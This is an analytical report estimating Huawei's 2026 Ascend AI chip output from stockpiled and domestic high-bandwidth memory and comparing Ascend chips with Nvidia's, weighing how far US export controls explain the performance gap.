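A 910C has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM. A company with two million dies and four million stacks could assemble at most 500,000 chips, and half of its dies would go unused.

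Huawei stockpiled both dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and 13 million HBM stacks that China bought abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including seven million in the month between when the US announced its ban and when it began enforcing it. Before packaging losses, the dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the stacks for 1.6 million.

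China can replace the dies much faster than the memory. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that China could make enough logic dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026. They expected CXMT to make only about two million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. This gap is the main reason analysts think memory limits output in 2026.

The stock of TSMC dies also makes Huawei's past output a poor guide to how many dies SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the others had a single die, the chips from both years contain about two million compute dies. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million dies, which the TSMC stock alone could have supplied.

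### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model matches each Ascend chip to the memory that fits it, then adds up the chips. XMC, listed in the table, is a smaller Chinese memory maker.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.81 | 350,000 |
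| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 890,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the difference is probably due to rounding. This total is less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

The newer 910C makes up 29 percent of the chips and 39 percent of the compute, so it still adds less compute in total than the older chip. When the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out, Huawei will be unable to keep making the 910C, its strongest chip, unless it finds other HBM.

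Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. This is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be, because both totals may be based on the same company targets. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's model are 950PRs, and their number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

### The model's inputs

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracts the stacks used to make 300,000 910Bs, with four each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips hold 6.1 million stacks, so Huawei used 7.6 million if 80 percent of packages worked. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs at the same package yield. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks some of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled memory, which left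 more of the stockpile for 2026.

The 13 million figure matches Patel and colleagues' count, so the two estimates are not independent. The result also depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stacks. If that share were 70 percent instead of 80, Huawei would have 1.3 million fewer stacks and could make 130,000 fewer 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate at the end of 2026 and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. These two adjustments cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

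A simple example gives a similar reduction. If CXMT increases its wafer starts linearly, it starts about 86,000 wafers between January and July 2026. Wafers from late 2025 add at most 25,000, which brings the total to at most about 111,000, compared with the 360,000 obtained by multiplying 30,000 by 12.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and that the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory. Huawei lists a 144-gigabyte version too. If it made only the larger version, the same memory would equip a third fewer chips.

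Epoch AI calls the estimate of smuggled HBM speculative. It assumes that the unusually high revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, which allegedly sold restricted HBM to China, came from smuggling, and converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025. The price is also doubtful. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites people who say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At a higher price, the same revenue would represent less memory.

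Epoch AI thinks the 950PR does not use HBM, which contradicts Huawei's description of the chip. It bases this partly on a purported picture in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The chip's memory bandwidth is better evidence, because it is half that of the 910C for the same capacity. The timing is also better evidence, because the 950PR entered production when CXMT was making very little HBM. If the 950PR does use HBM, domestic supply could support far fewer than 750,000 of them in addition to the 950DTs.

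The next table changes one assumption at a time, always in the direction that lowers output:

| Change | Fewer chips | Fewer H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei got 70 percent of the stockpile | 130,000 | 105,000 |
| All 950DTs have 144 GB | 107,000 | 54,000 |
| Smuggled HBM cost $45 per gigabyte | 153,000 | 108,000 |
| Huawei makes half as many 950PRs | 375,000 | 190,000 |

All four together would cut the total roughly in half. The total could also be too low, and Epoch AI's range extends up to 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

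### Whether logic dies could run short as well

If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, something other than a shortage of HBM must limit production of half of Huawei's chips. The limit could be logic dies, packaging, other memory or demand.

The yields in Epoch AI's worked example for SMIC allow a rough estimate of the wafers needed. If a fifth of packages are lost, the 1.07 million chips of the 950 generation need about 2.7 million dies. Making them takes 4,400 wafers a month at a yield of 35 percent, or 9,700 at the 16 percent calculated for a process with more defects. If SMIC also has to make all the dies for the 910Cs, the total reaches about 16,000.

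If China can make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues estimate, Ascend chips would leave plenty for phones and other designers. Ascend chips would use most of the advanced wafers if capacity is under 20,000 a month, which is Nikkei's figure, and the lower yield is right.

Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's phone business, gave some support to the tighter estimate on September 29, 2026. According to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), Yu said China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not keep up with demand and that Ascend chips and phone chips needed the same capacity. Huawei still had enough for its planned phone shipments. So HBM probably limits the 910C and 950DT, while logic may limit the 950PR.

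### Why other estimates differ

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a median and a high scenario. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates only what domestic HBM could support.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Memory counted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | CXMT only |
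| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | not modelled |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | not modelled |
| AI Frontiers | – | about 600,000 | domestic HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | all sources |

The estimates for 2026 differ mostly because they include memory from different sources. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, but only 240,000 of them use domestic HBM, which is close to Patel and colleagues' estimate of 250,000 to 300,000. Those 240,000 chips would hold 23 million gigabytes of HBM, compared with 32 million in 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, so Epoch AI is somewhat more pessimistic about domestic supply.

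AI Frontiers gives a higher estimate of about seven million units of domestic HBM in 2026. It calls these units dies, but they must be complete stacks for its calculation to work, since it applies a 70 percent yield and divides by eight units per chip to get about 610,000 chips.

McGuire's median for 2025 is probably too low. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that year, but three months earlier Patel and colleagues, writing for the same firm, had estimated 805,000. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 was a forecast for 2026 production using domestic memory. The 800,000 that McGuire calls double the highest public estimates is therefore close to SemiAnalysis's central estimate.

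Huawei's deployments also point to the higher figures. The company had installed more than 1,000 910C SuperPoDs by September 2026, which would contain at least 384,000 chips if every system is full-size. Production of 200,000 chips a year since the start of 2025 would have yielded only about 350,000 by then, leaving none for smaller servers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) counts compute instead of chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is the basis for IFP's estimate that China would produce 1 to 4 percent as much compute as the United States in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. IFP also calculates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the US would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. Much of that range comes from whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 or FP4 peak, rather than from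 uncertainty about Chinese production.

IFP's 2026 share is lower than Epoch AI's partly because IFP compares China with all US production, including chips from companies other than Nvidia. IFP also starts from domestic production capacity, while Epoch AI includes the foreign stockpile.

#### The other Chinese designers

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of domestic AI compute at 80 percent. If that share holds for 2026, China's total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including 220,000 from other designers. Cambricon's reported target of 500,000 chips would supply about 150,000 of those 220,000 if each chip had the 590's estimated peak performance.

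The newer Cambricon 690 would give more compute per chip but use more memory. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026) cites a broker's report that lists it at more than 700 TFLOPS in FP16 with 196 gigabytes of HBM3, about 50 percent more memory than a 910C. Cambricon had not officially released the chip by September.

### Supply since September 2026

Huawei had been exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, but it has now put that expansion off. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026) reports that Huawei is limiting foreign deliveries because it cannot meet demand at home. Eric Xu said Ascend production fell far short of domestic needs and Huawei had no plans for a full overseas push, according to Huxiu. Xu also urged suppliers to work faster and produce more.

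Output can hold steady or grow during a shortage. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu's claim that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, though Huawei based the claim on its own data and gave no market shares. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, found that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

Customers have said little in public, but prices have risen sharply. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. Wallstreetcn gives the details:

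| Card | Earlier price (yuan) | Price in September 2026 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | about 60,000 | more than 80,000 |
| 910C | about 90,000 | more than 110,000 |
| 950DT | about 167,000–208,000 (derived) | more than 250,000 |

The 950DT costs about three times as much as the 950PR, although both have the same compute dies and the same rated peak. The 950DT's faster memory probably accounts for most of the difference. But the 950PR's price rose by a third, more than the 910C's, and a shortage of HBM cannot directly explain that increase if the 950PR does not use HBM.

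ByteDance has also turned to smaller suppliers. Huawei is its largest supplier of AI chips, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. Iluvatar has doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance for 2026 to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance did not comment on the report.

#### CXMT's newer memory

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a faster generation of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, an early run made before a process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027.

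In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One person said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT did not comment. Its willingness to start production at such low yields suggests buyers will pay a great deal for domestic HBM.

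Because a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip, this production will add almost nothing to the 2026 count. It also makes it less certain that CXMT and XMC can supply memory for 240,000 950DTs, as Epoch AI expects. Each 950DT needs 4 TB/s of bandwidth from four memory stacks, or 1 TB/s per stack, the same as in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei's custom memory may reach that speed even if standard product names don't indicate it, but CXMT's reported progress makes large deliveries in 2026 less likely.

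#### Doubts about the 950 numbers

Xu's comments on timing support the same conclusion. Huxiu reports that 950DT SuperPoDs were still in testing and that Xu expected volume deliveries around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Xu also said that only modest numbers of the 950PR had reached the market, which is hard to reconcile with 750,000 in the year. Huawei had announced on September 17 that 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, but Xu's account deserves more weight because it is more specific and less flattering to the company.

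Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on these chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the prices from early in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about 84 billion yuan, or $12 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Selling 320,000 950DTs as well would add more than $7 billion, pushing the total well above what Huawei expected. But large customers may pay less than the quoted prices, and Huawei may not sell every chip in the year it makes it.

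Without any 950DTs, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.18 million chips and about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

### More compute from weaker chips

The total compute Huawei produces can rise even though its newest chip has a lower peak. For 2025, the calculation below uses shipment figures from Patel and colleagues and assumes every chip other than the 910Cs was a 910B with a peak of 350 TFLOPS. For 2026, it uses Epoch AI's estimate.

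| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 805,000 | 1.5 million | up 86 percent |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.72 | 0.59 | down about a fifth |
| Total H100-equivalents | 580,000 | 880,000 | up about half |

Even without the doubtful 950DTs, the total would rise by a quarter. Huawei can finish 950PRs without scarce HBM, and a 950DT needs four stacks where a 910C needs eight. A million stacks could equip 125,000 910Cs (101,000 H100-equivalents) or 250,000 950DTs (126,000 H100-equivalents). The two chips use different kinds of stack, so Huawei cannot simply swap one kind for the other, but the 950DT can provide more compute from a given number of stacks despite its lower peak per chip.

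After 2026, growth depends mainly on how fast China can expand its own HBM production. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 55,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that domestic HBM alone would let Huawei produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly eight times the 120,000 it could support in 2026. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall to 65 percent by 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

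In an optimistic case that Epoch AI sketches for 2030, China starts two million DRAM wafers a month, counting both ordinary computer memory and HBM, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. The estimate assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 and that the chip has 384 gigabytes of memory, a figure Epoch AI considers highly uncertain. It also assumes that memory remains the limit, so output will be lower if packaging or logic dies run short first.

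## The gap with Nvidia and how much of it the controls explain

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and each has much lower peak performance. Analysts express this performance gap either as a ratio between two chips on the same date or as the number of years since Nvidia first sold a chip as fast as Huawei's. The two measures give different impressions of the gap, and neither shows what caused it.

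### The gap as a ratio

The table compares each Nvidia flagship with the highest-TPP Ascend chip of about the same time. It excludes FP4 from TPP so that the extra 4-bit circuits in some chips don't distort the ratio. The peaks for Blackwell (the B200 and B300) vary by about 10 percent between versions. Rubin's 8-bit peak is half its FP4 peak, assuming the usual ratio.

| Nvidia chip | Year | 8-bit peak (PFLOPS) | FP4 peak (PFLOPS) | TPP without FP4 | Best Ascend chip | Ratio |
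|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.62 | – | 4,992 | 910 (5,120) | 1.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | – | 15,832 | 910B (6,400) | 2.5 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4.5–5 | 9–10 | 36,000–40,000 | 910C (12,800) | 2.8–3.1 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4.5–5 | 13.5–15 | 36,000–40,000 | 910C (12,800) | 2.8–3.1 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 140,000 | 910C (12,800) | 10.9 |

From the A100 to Rubin, Nvidia's TPP rises 28-fold in a little over six years, or about 70 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar long-run rate for the FP16 peak of Nvidia's top data-centre chips, which grew 68.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, doubling every 1.32 years. Across all 102 chips in their study, the doubling time was 1.43 years.

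The ratio of Nvidia's peak performance to Huawei's hardly changed between 2022 and 2025. Nvidia put two large dies in a package with Blackwell, and Huawei did the same with the 910C. Rubin then raised Nvidia's 8-bit peak by a factor of 3.5 to 3.9 in one generation, while Huawei's next chip, the 950, had a lower TPP than the 910C.

#### Two routes to seventeen

Two well-known estimates put the gap in 2027 at about seventeen times, but they seem to compare different chips. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that, measured by TPP, Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Those numbers fit a comparison with the 910C at 752 TFLOPS, a TPP of 12,032. Blackwell Ultra's 15 PFLOPS in FP4 gives a TPP of 60,000, or 5.0 times as much. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in inference, which gives a TPP of 200,000,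 or 16.6 times as much. That figure depends on hardware that compresses data during the calculation, and with Rubin's ordinary peak of 35 PFLOPS the ratio falls to 11.6.

Epoch AI puts the gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 at 6.75 times (13.5 against 2 PFLOPS in FP4) and expects it to reach roughly 17.5 times in 2027. Two pairs of chips give exactly 17.5, Rubin and the Ascend 950 (35 against 2 PFLOPS) and Rubin's successor, Rubin Ultra, and the Ascend 960 (70 against 4). The first pair is the better basis for a 2027 figure. Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to have between one and two times Rubin's FP4 peak, which makes 70 PFLOPS the top of its range, and its central estimate is 38. It also cites reports that the densest Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028.

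Epoch AI's comparison uses Huawei's older schedule, in which the 960 arrived at the end of 2027. With the earlier dates reported in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the ratios change as follows:

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Ratio in FP8 | Ratio in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Rubin | 950 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| From early 2027 | Rubin | 960DT | 8.8 | 8.8 |
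| From the third quarter of 2027 | Rubin | 960PR | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra | 970 | 4.9–9.7 | 2.5–5.0 |

If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 17.5-fold gap will last only until the 960DT goes on sale. The further fall to 4.4-fold comes from the 960PR's extra FP4 circuits, so a developer working in 8 bits will still face a nearly ninefold gap. The last row is the least certain. It leaves out Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028, because Feynman has no published peak.

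#### Bandwidth and price

The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. The B300 has 8 TB/s and the 950DT has 4 TB/s, a ratio of 2. Rubin's 22 TB/s raises the ratio to 5.5, and the 960DT's 9.6 TB/s should lower it to 2.3.

Epoch AI also compares the chips by price, assuming $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 throughput per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT's price has since risen, and at the September price of 250,000 yuan, or about $36,000, Nvidia's advantage is about six times in throughput per dollar and 1.8 times in bandwidth per dollar. Chinese buyers may be unable to get a B300 at $40,000, or at all, so these ratios describe the two companies' products better than the options those buyers have.

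### The gap in years

The delay is the time between an Ascend chip's launch and the earlier date when Nvidia's best chip reached the same TPP. Most Ascend chips fall between two Nvidia generations, so the dates below assume Nvidia's peak grew at a steady rate between launches. The 970 and 980 rows assume launches at the end of 2028 and 2029, respectively.

| Ascend chip | Released | TPP without FP4 | Nvidia reached this TPP | Delay |
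|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | August 2019 | 5,120 | mid-2020 | none; about nine months ahead |
| 910B | late 2022 | 6,400 | late 2020 | 1.9 years |
| 910C | early 2025 | 12,800 | spring 2022 | 2.8 years |
| 950 | early 2026 | 8,000 | spring 2021 | 4.7 years |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 16,000 | late 2022 | 4.3 years |
| 970 | 2028 | 28,800 | spring 2024 | about 4.5 years |
| 980 | 2029 | 57,600 | mid-2025 | about 4.3 years |

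Epoch AI says that Huawei trails Nvidia by three to four years and will continue to do so until at least 2030. The forecast of a steady gap holds up, but in 8-bit arithmetic the gap is somewhat longer. Epoch AI arrives at four years because the 950 has half the peak of the H100, which dates from 2022. But a chip with half the H100's peak has not caught up with it, so four years is a minimum.

Whether Huawei is catching up now depends on the number format, and the delay is shorter in FP4. Epoch AI expected the 970 to be the first Ascend chip close to the B200, four years after it. In the revised plan, the 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027 with 8 PFLOPS of FP4, which is 80 to 89 percent of the B200's peak, less than three years after the B200. The 970's 14 PFLOPS of FP4 would roughly match the B300 after about three years, but its FP8 peak of 3.6 PFLOPS is at most 80 percent of the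 B200's.

### How the ratio can widen while the delay stays the same

If Huawei always sold a chip equal to Nvidia's flagship of L years earlier, the ratio between the two companies would be:

**ratio = Nvidia's peak today ÷ Nvidia's peak L years ago**

If Huawei trails Nvidia by a constant L years, the ratio between their chips' TPP equals Nvidia's growth over the past L years. With a constant delay of four years, Huawei would have had an A100-class chip in 2024 and an H100-class chip in 2026. The B200's TPP is 7.2 times the A100's, and Rubin's is 8.8 times the H100's. The ratio would therefore have risen from 7.2 to 8.8 without Huawei falling further behind in time, because Nvidia improved faster in the later period.

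Comparing chips in different number formats enlarges the effect. The B200's FP4 peak is at least 14 times the A100's 8-bit peak, and Rubin's FP4 peak is about 18 times the H100's 8-bit peak.

The formula also explains why the bandwidth gap is smaller. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth in Nvidia's top chips grew 29.6 percent a year. At that rate, a four-year delay produces a ratio of 2.8, compared with 8.1 at 68.7 percent a year.

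Both the ratio and the delay grew between 2019 and 2026. The delay is steady only in the roadmap through 2029, and that depends on three chips Huawei has yet to release: the 960DT, the 970 and the 980.

People in the debate tend to choose the measure that helps them. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, leads with the ratios of five and seventeen, which make Huawei look like no competitor. Huawei's executives talk about annual launches, doubled compute and earlier dates. A critic who thinks the controls have gained little time can cite a delay of three or four years, which sounds short. The ratio is more useful to a company buying chips now, because it indicates how many Ascend chips would replace one from Nvidia. A government estimating how long its lead will last needs to know the delay.

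### Four explanations

Washington research groups most often say that the controls caused much of the gap. CSET concluded that they had "almost certainly slowed Huawei's progress." McGuire goes further, writing of Huawei that "it is evidence that the controls are working." Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls because they limit both the manufacturing process and the supply of memory. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by Chris Miller, describes what might have happened without the controls. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and bought many more, the government would have added money, and SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC.

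A related explanation is that smuggling and stockpiles hid the effect of the controls for several years. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI, and stockpiled foreign memory before the ban. On this view, Huawei's 2024 and 2025 chips showed what it could do with foreign parts, and 2026 is the first year the controls have had their full effect.

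Critics reply that the controls helped China's chip industry by removing its strongest competitor. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says they "supercharged" a decades-long drive for self-sufficiency, though it also quotes an analyst, Sanders, who says the controls still greatly hinder Chinese AI development. Jensen Huang makes a similar argument when he warns about leaving the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the example of Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution but failed to stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. They see little evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls is likely to last.

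Much of the gap might exist even without the controls. Nvidia has led the market for years, including over American rivals with full access to TSMC. TSMC also made the first Ascend 910, which CSET notes matched the A100 on paper but fell short in practice.

### Huawei before and after it lost TSMC

Huawei's history is the strongest evidence that the controls mattered. In 2019 it launched the 910, made by TSMC, whose fastest model reached 320 TFLOPS, compared with 312 for Nvidia's A100 a year later. The 910 also used much less silicon. Its TPP was up to 8.2 per square millimetre, even counting its input-output die, compared with about 6.0 for the A100's 826 mm² die.

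After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its chip for a Chinese factory, and the resulting 910B had 1.2 times the peak performance of its predecessor. CSET points out that Nvidia and AMD each roughly tripled peak performance between generations, Nvidia from 312 to 989.5 TFLOPS and AMD from 383 to 1,307. If Huawei had matched Nvidia's growth, the 910B would have reached about 1,015 TFLOPS instead of 400, and the 2.5-fold gap of 2022 would not have existed.

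That calculation assumes that Huawei would have kept pace with the leaders, but a single successful chip is weak evidence for that. Besides losing its foundry, Huawei had its access to American design software restricted by the Entity List. It also chose to give up some peak performance by using silicon for a larger cache, 32-bit circuits and a second vector unit. The comparison shows that something held Huawei back after 2020, but it can't separate the effect of losing the foundry from the effects of the other restrictions or Huawei's design decisions.

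### Chinese designers that kept TSMC longer

Chinese companies that kept access to TSMC after Huawei lost it did not, on the whole, do better than Huawei, which suggests that losing TSMC was not what held Huawei back. Cambricon's MLU290 of January 2021 had 82 percent of the A100's TPP. Cambricon could use TSMC for almost two more years, but its next chip was weaker. By the time the 590 reached volume production in late 2024, the B200 had at least seven times its TPP, or about nine times if McGuire is right that the 590 has 80 percent of the A100's performance. MetaX's C500 of 2023, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, reached at most 280 TFLOPS.

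These cases count against a simple version of the first explanation, because access to a leading foundry was not enough to close the gap with Nvidia. But Cambricon and MetaX had less money and experience than Huawei, and Cambricon aimed the MLU370 at a cheaper part of the market. The rules also affected companies that still had access. The C500's 16-bit peak gives a TPP of 4,480, just below the 4,800 limit of October 2022. That may be a coincidence, but MetaX may also have designed the chip to stay under the limit, in which case it could have designed a faster one.

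Biren's BR100 is the exception, with a claimed TPP slightly above that of the H100 in the same year, although Biren designed it for an older TSMC process than Nvidia used. If the claim is accurate, at least one Chinese team could have matched Nvidia's peak in 2022 with a foreign foundry, and the controls prevented it.

The BR100, a 7 nm design, also weakens the argument that a 7 nm process alone keeps Chinese chips far behind. SMIC's yield, its clock speeds or the supply of memory may have mattered more than its transistor density. The evidence can't settle this because Biren never mass-produced the chip. Nobody knows what the yield would have been, how much of the peak performance ordinary programs could have used, or whether Biren could have followed it with a competitive successor.

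### AMD and Intel

AMD, an American company outside the controls, is another comparison. In 2017, Nvidia's best data-centre chip had 5.1 times the FP16 peak of AMD's. AMD added matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its MI355X had 1.12 times the FP16 peak of Nvidia's B300, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. With access to TSMC and foreign memory, AMD thus closed a fivefold gap in eight years. Over a similar period, Huawei went from parity with Nvidia to trailing it by a factor of about three.

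AMD's success shows that Nvidia's lead in peak performance was not inevitable, but Huawei might not have done as well even without the controls, because AMD had designed graphics processors for much longer. Intel's record is another reason for doubt. Intel's Max 1550 of 2023 had an FP16 peak similar to the H100's, but the best Intel chip in the study for 2024 was a more general-purpose product with a much lower peak.

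Even AMD still trails Nvidia when each chip is compared in its fastest format, and Del Sozzo and colleagues do not think AMD's gains are large enough to threaten Nvidia's market position, partly because of CUDA. The fourth explanation is therefore more convincing for sales and usable performance than for peak performance. Without controls, Huawei might have matched Nvidia's datasheet specifications and still sold far fewer chips abroad.

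### The smaller dies of the 950

If foreign parts hid the effect of the controls, Huawei's chips should get worse when those parts run out. The 950 fits this prediction, since it has about 40 percent less compute silicon than the 910C. With the 910C's area, the 950 would have a TPP of about 13,300 instead of 8,000, and Rubin's TPP would be about 10.5 times as high instead of 17.5 times.

McGuire goes further, writing that the drop could mean TSMC illicitly made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. Estimates of TSMC's deliveries are high enough to cover most of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025. But the 910B appeared in Huawei's documents in October 2022, before the illicit production, which McGuire dates to 2023 and 2024. SMIC probably made at least the first 910Bs, so it could make the large die, though perhaps not cheaply.

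The smaller dies may also have other causes. Huawei was short of fast memory, and a chip with less memory bandwidth has less use for extra arithmetic units. Smaller dies also gave Huawei more chips from each wafer, which would have been attractive with any foundry that had limited capacity. Most of these causes trace back to controls on equipment or memory, so the 950 is better evidence that the controls together reduced the peak compute of Huawei's chips than that any single control did.

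### The protected market

Sales figures partly support the view that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent. More sales give Huawei and its Chinese rivals more money for research and more users to find faults in their software.

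However, market share is a poor measure of chip quality. Even if domestic supply had not grown at all, an 84 percent cut in imports would have raised the domestic share from 10 to 41 percent. Domestic supply did grow, but the peak performance of Huawei's best die barely changed between 2022 and 2025, when the protection should have begun to help. The earlier date for the 960DT may be a first sign of faster progress.

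American rules also provided only part of Chinese chipmakers' protection from Nvidia. According to AI Frontiers, China legally imported around a million of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips in 2024, two years after the first performance thresholds. Beijing later closed much of the market itself. According to Eye on China, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the central government had not let companies buy them. Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the American controls, so it might have favoured domestic chips without them, but this would have been harder while Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best products.

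Some of the dispute arises because analysts are judging different outcomes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. AI Frontiers finds that the controls have badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but have not kept Chinese companies from building competitive models. These claims could both be true even if the controls have greatly reduced the peak performance of Chinese chips, because a developer can make up for weaker chips with better algorithms, rented computers abroad or smuggled hardware.

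### Dividing the gap into its causes

The table splits the 8-bit peak into silicon area, transistor density and everything else, assuming about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon in each Nvidia package.

| Nvidia's advantage over the Ascend 950 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Area of compute silicon | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Transistor density | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Everything else | 1.9 times | 4.4 times |
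| 8-bit peak | 4.5 times | 17.5 times |

Equipment controls directly limit the transistor density SMIC can achieve, and they limit die area through yield. On a logarithmic scale, density and die area account for about half of Rubin's advantage. Attributing all of that half to the controls would overstate their effect, because even without them, Huawei might not have been among the first customers for TSMC's newest process.

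The other half covers clock speed, power, and the share of the die that does matrix arithmetic. Design accounts for part of it. If the 950 matched the TPP per square millimetre that Biren claimed for the BR100, Rubin's advantage would fall from 17.5 times to about 11 times, with no improvement in SMIC's process. Rubin puts its input-output circuits on separate dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic, and the 950 appears to do the same, so this probably explains little of the gap.

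Another part of the gap comes from the process's effect on energy use, which transistor density doesn't capture. Newer transistors use less energy per operation, so a chip can run more of them at a higher speed before it overheats. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's power rating at 1,100 watts. The Atlas 350 card, which uses a reduced version of the 950PR, draws up to 600 watts and has an 8-bit peak of 0.78 PFLOPS. The B300 therefore does about three times as much arithmetic per watt. Some of that advantage comes from TSMC's process and some from Nvidia's engineers, but measuring each share would require the same design made in both factories.
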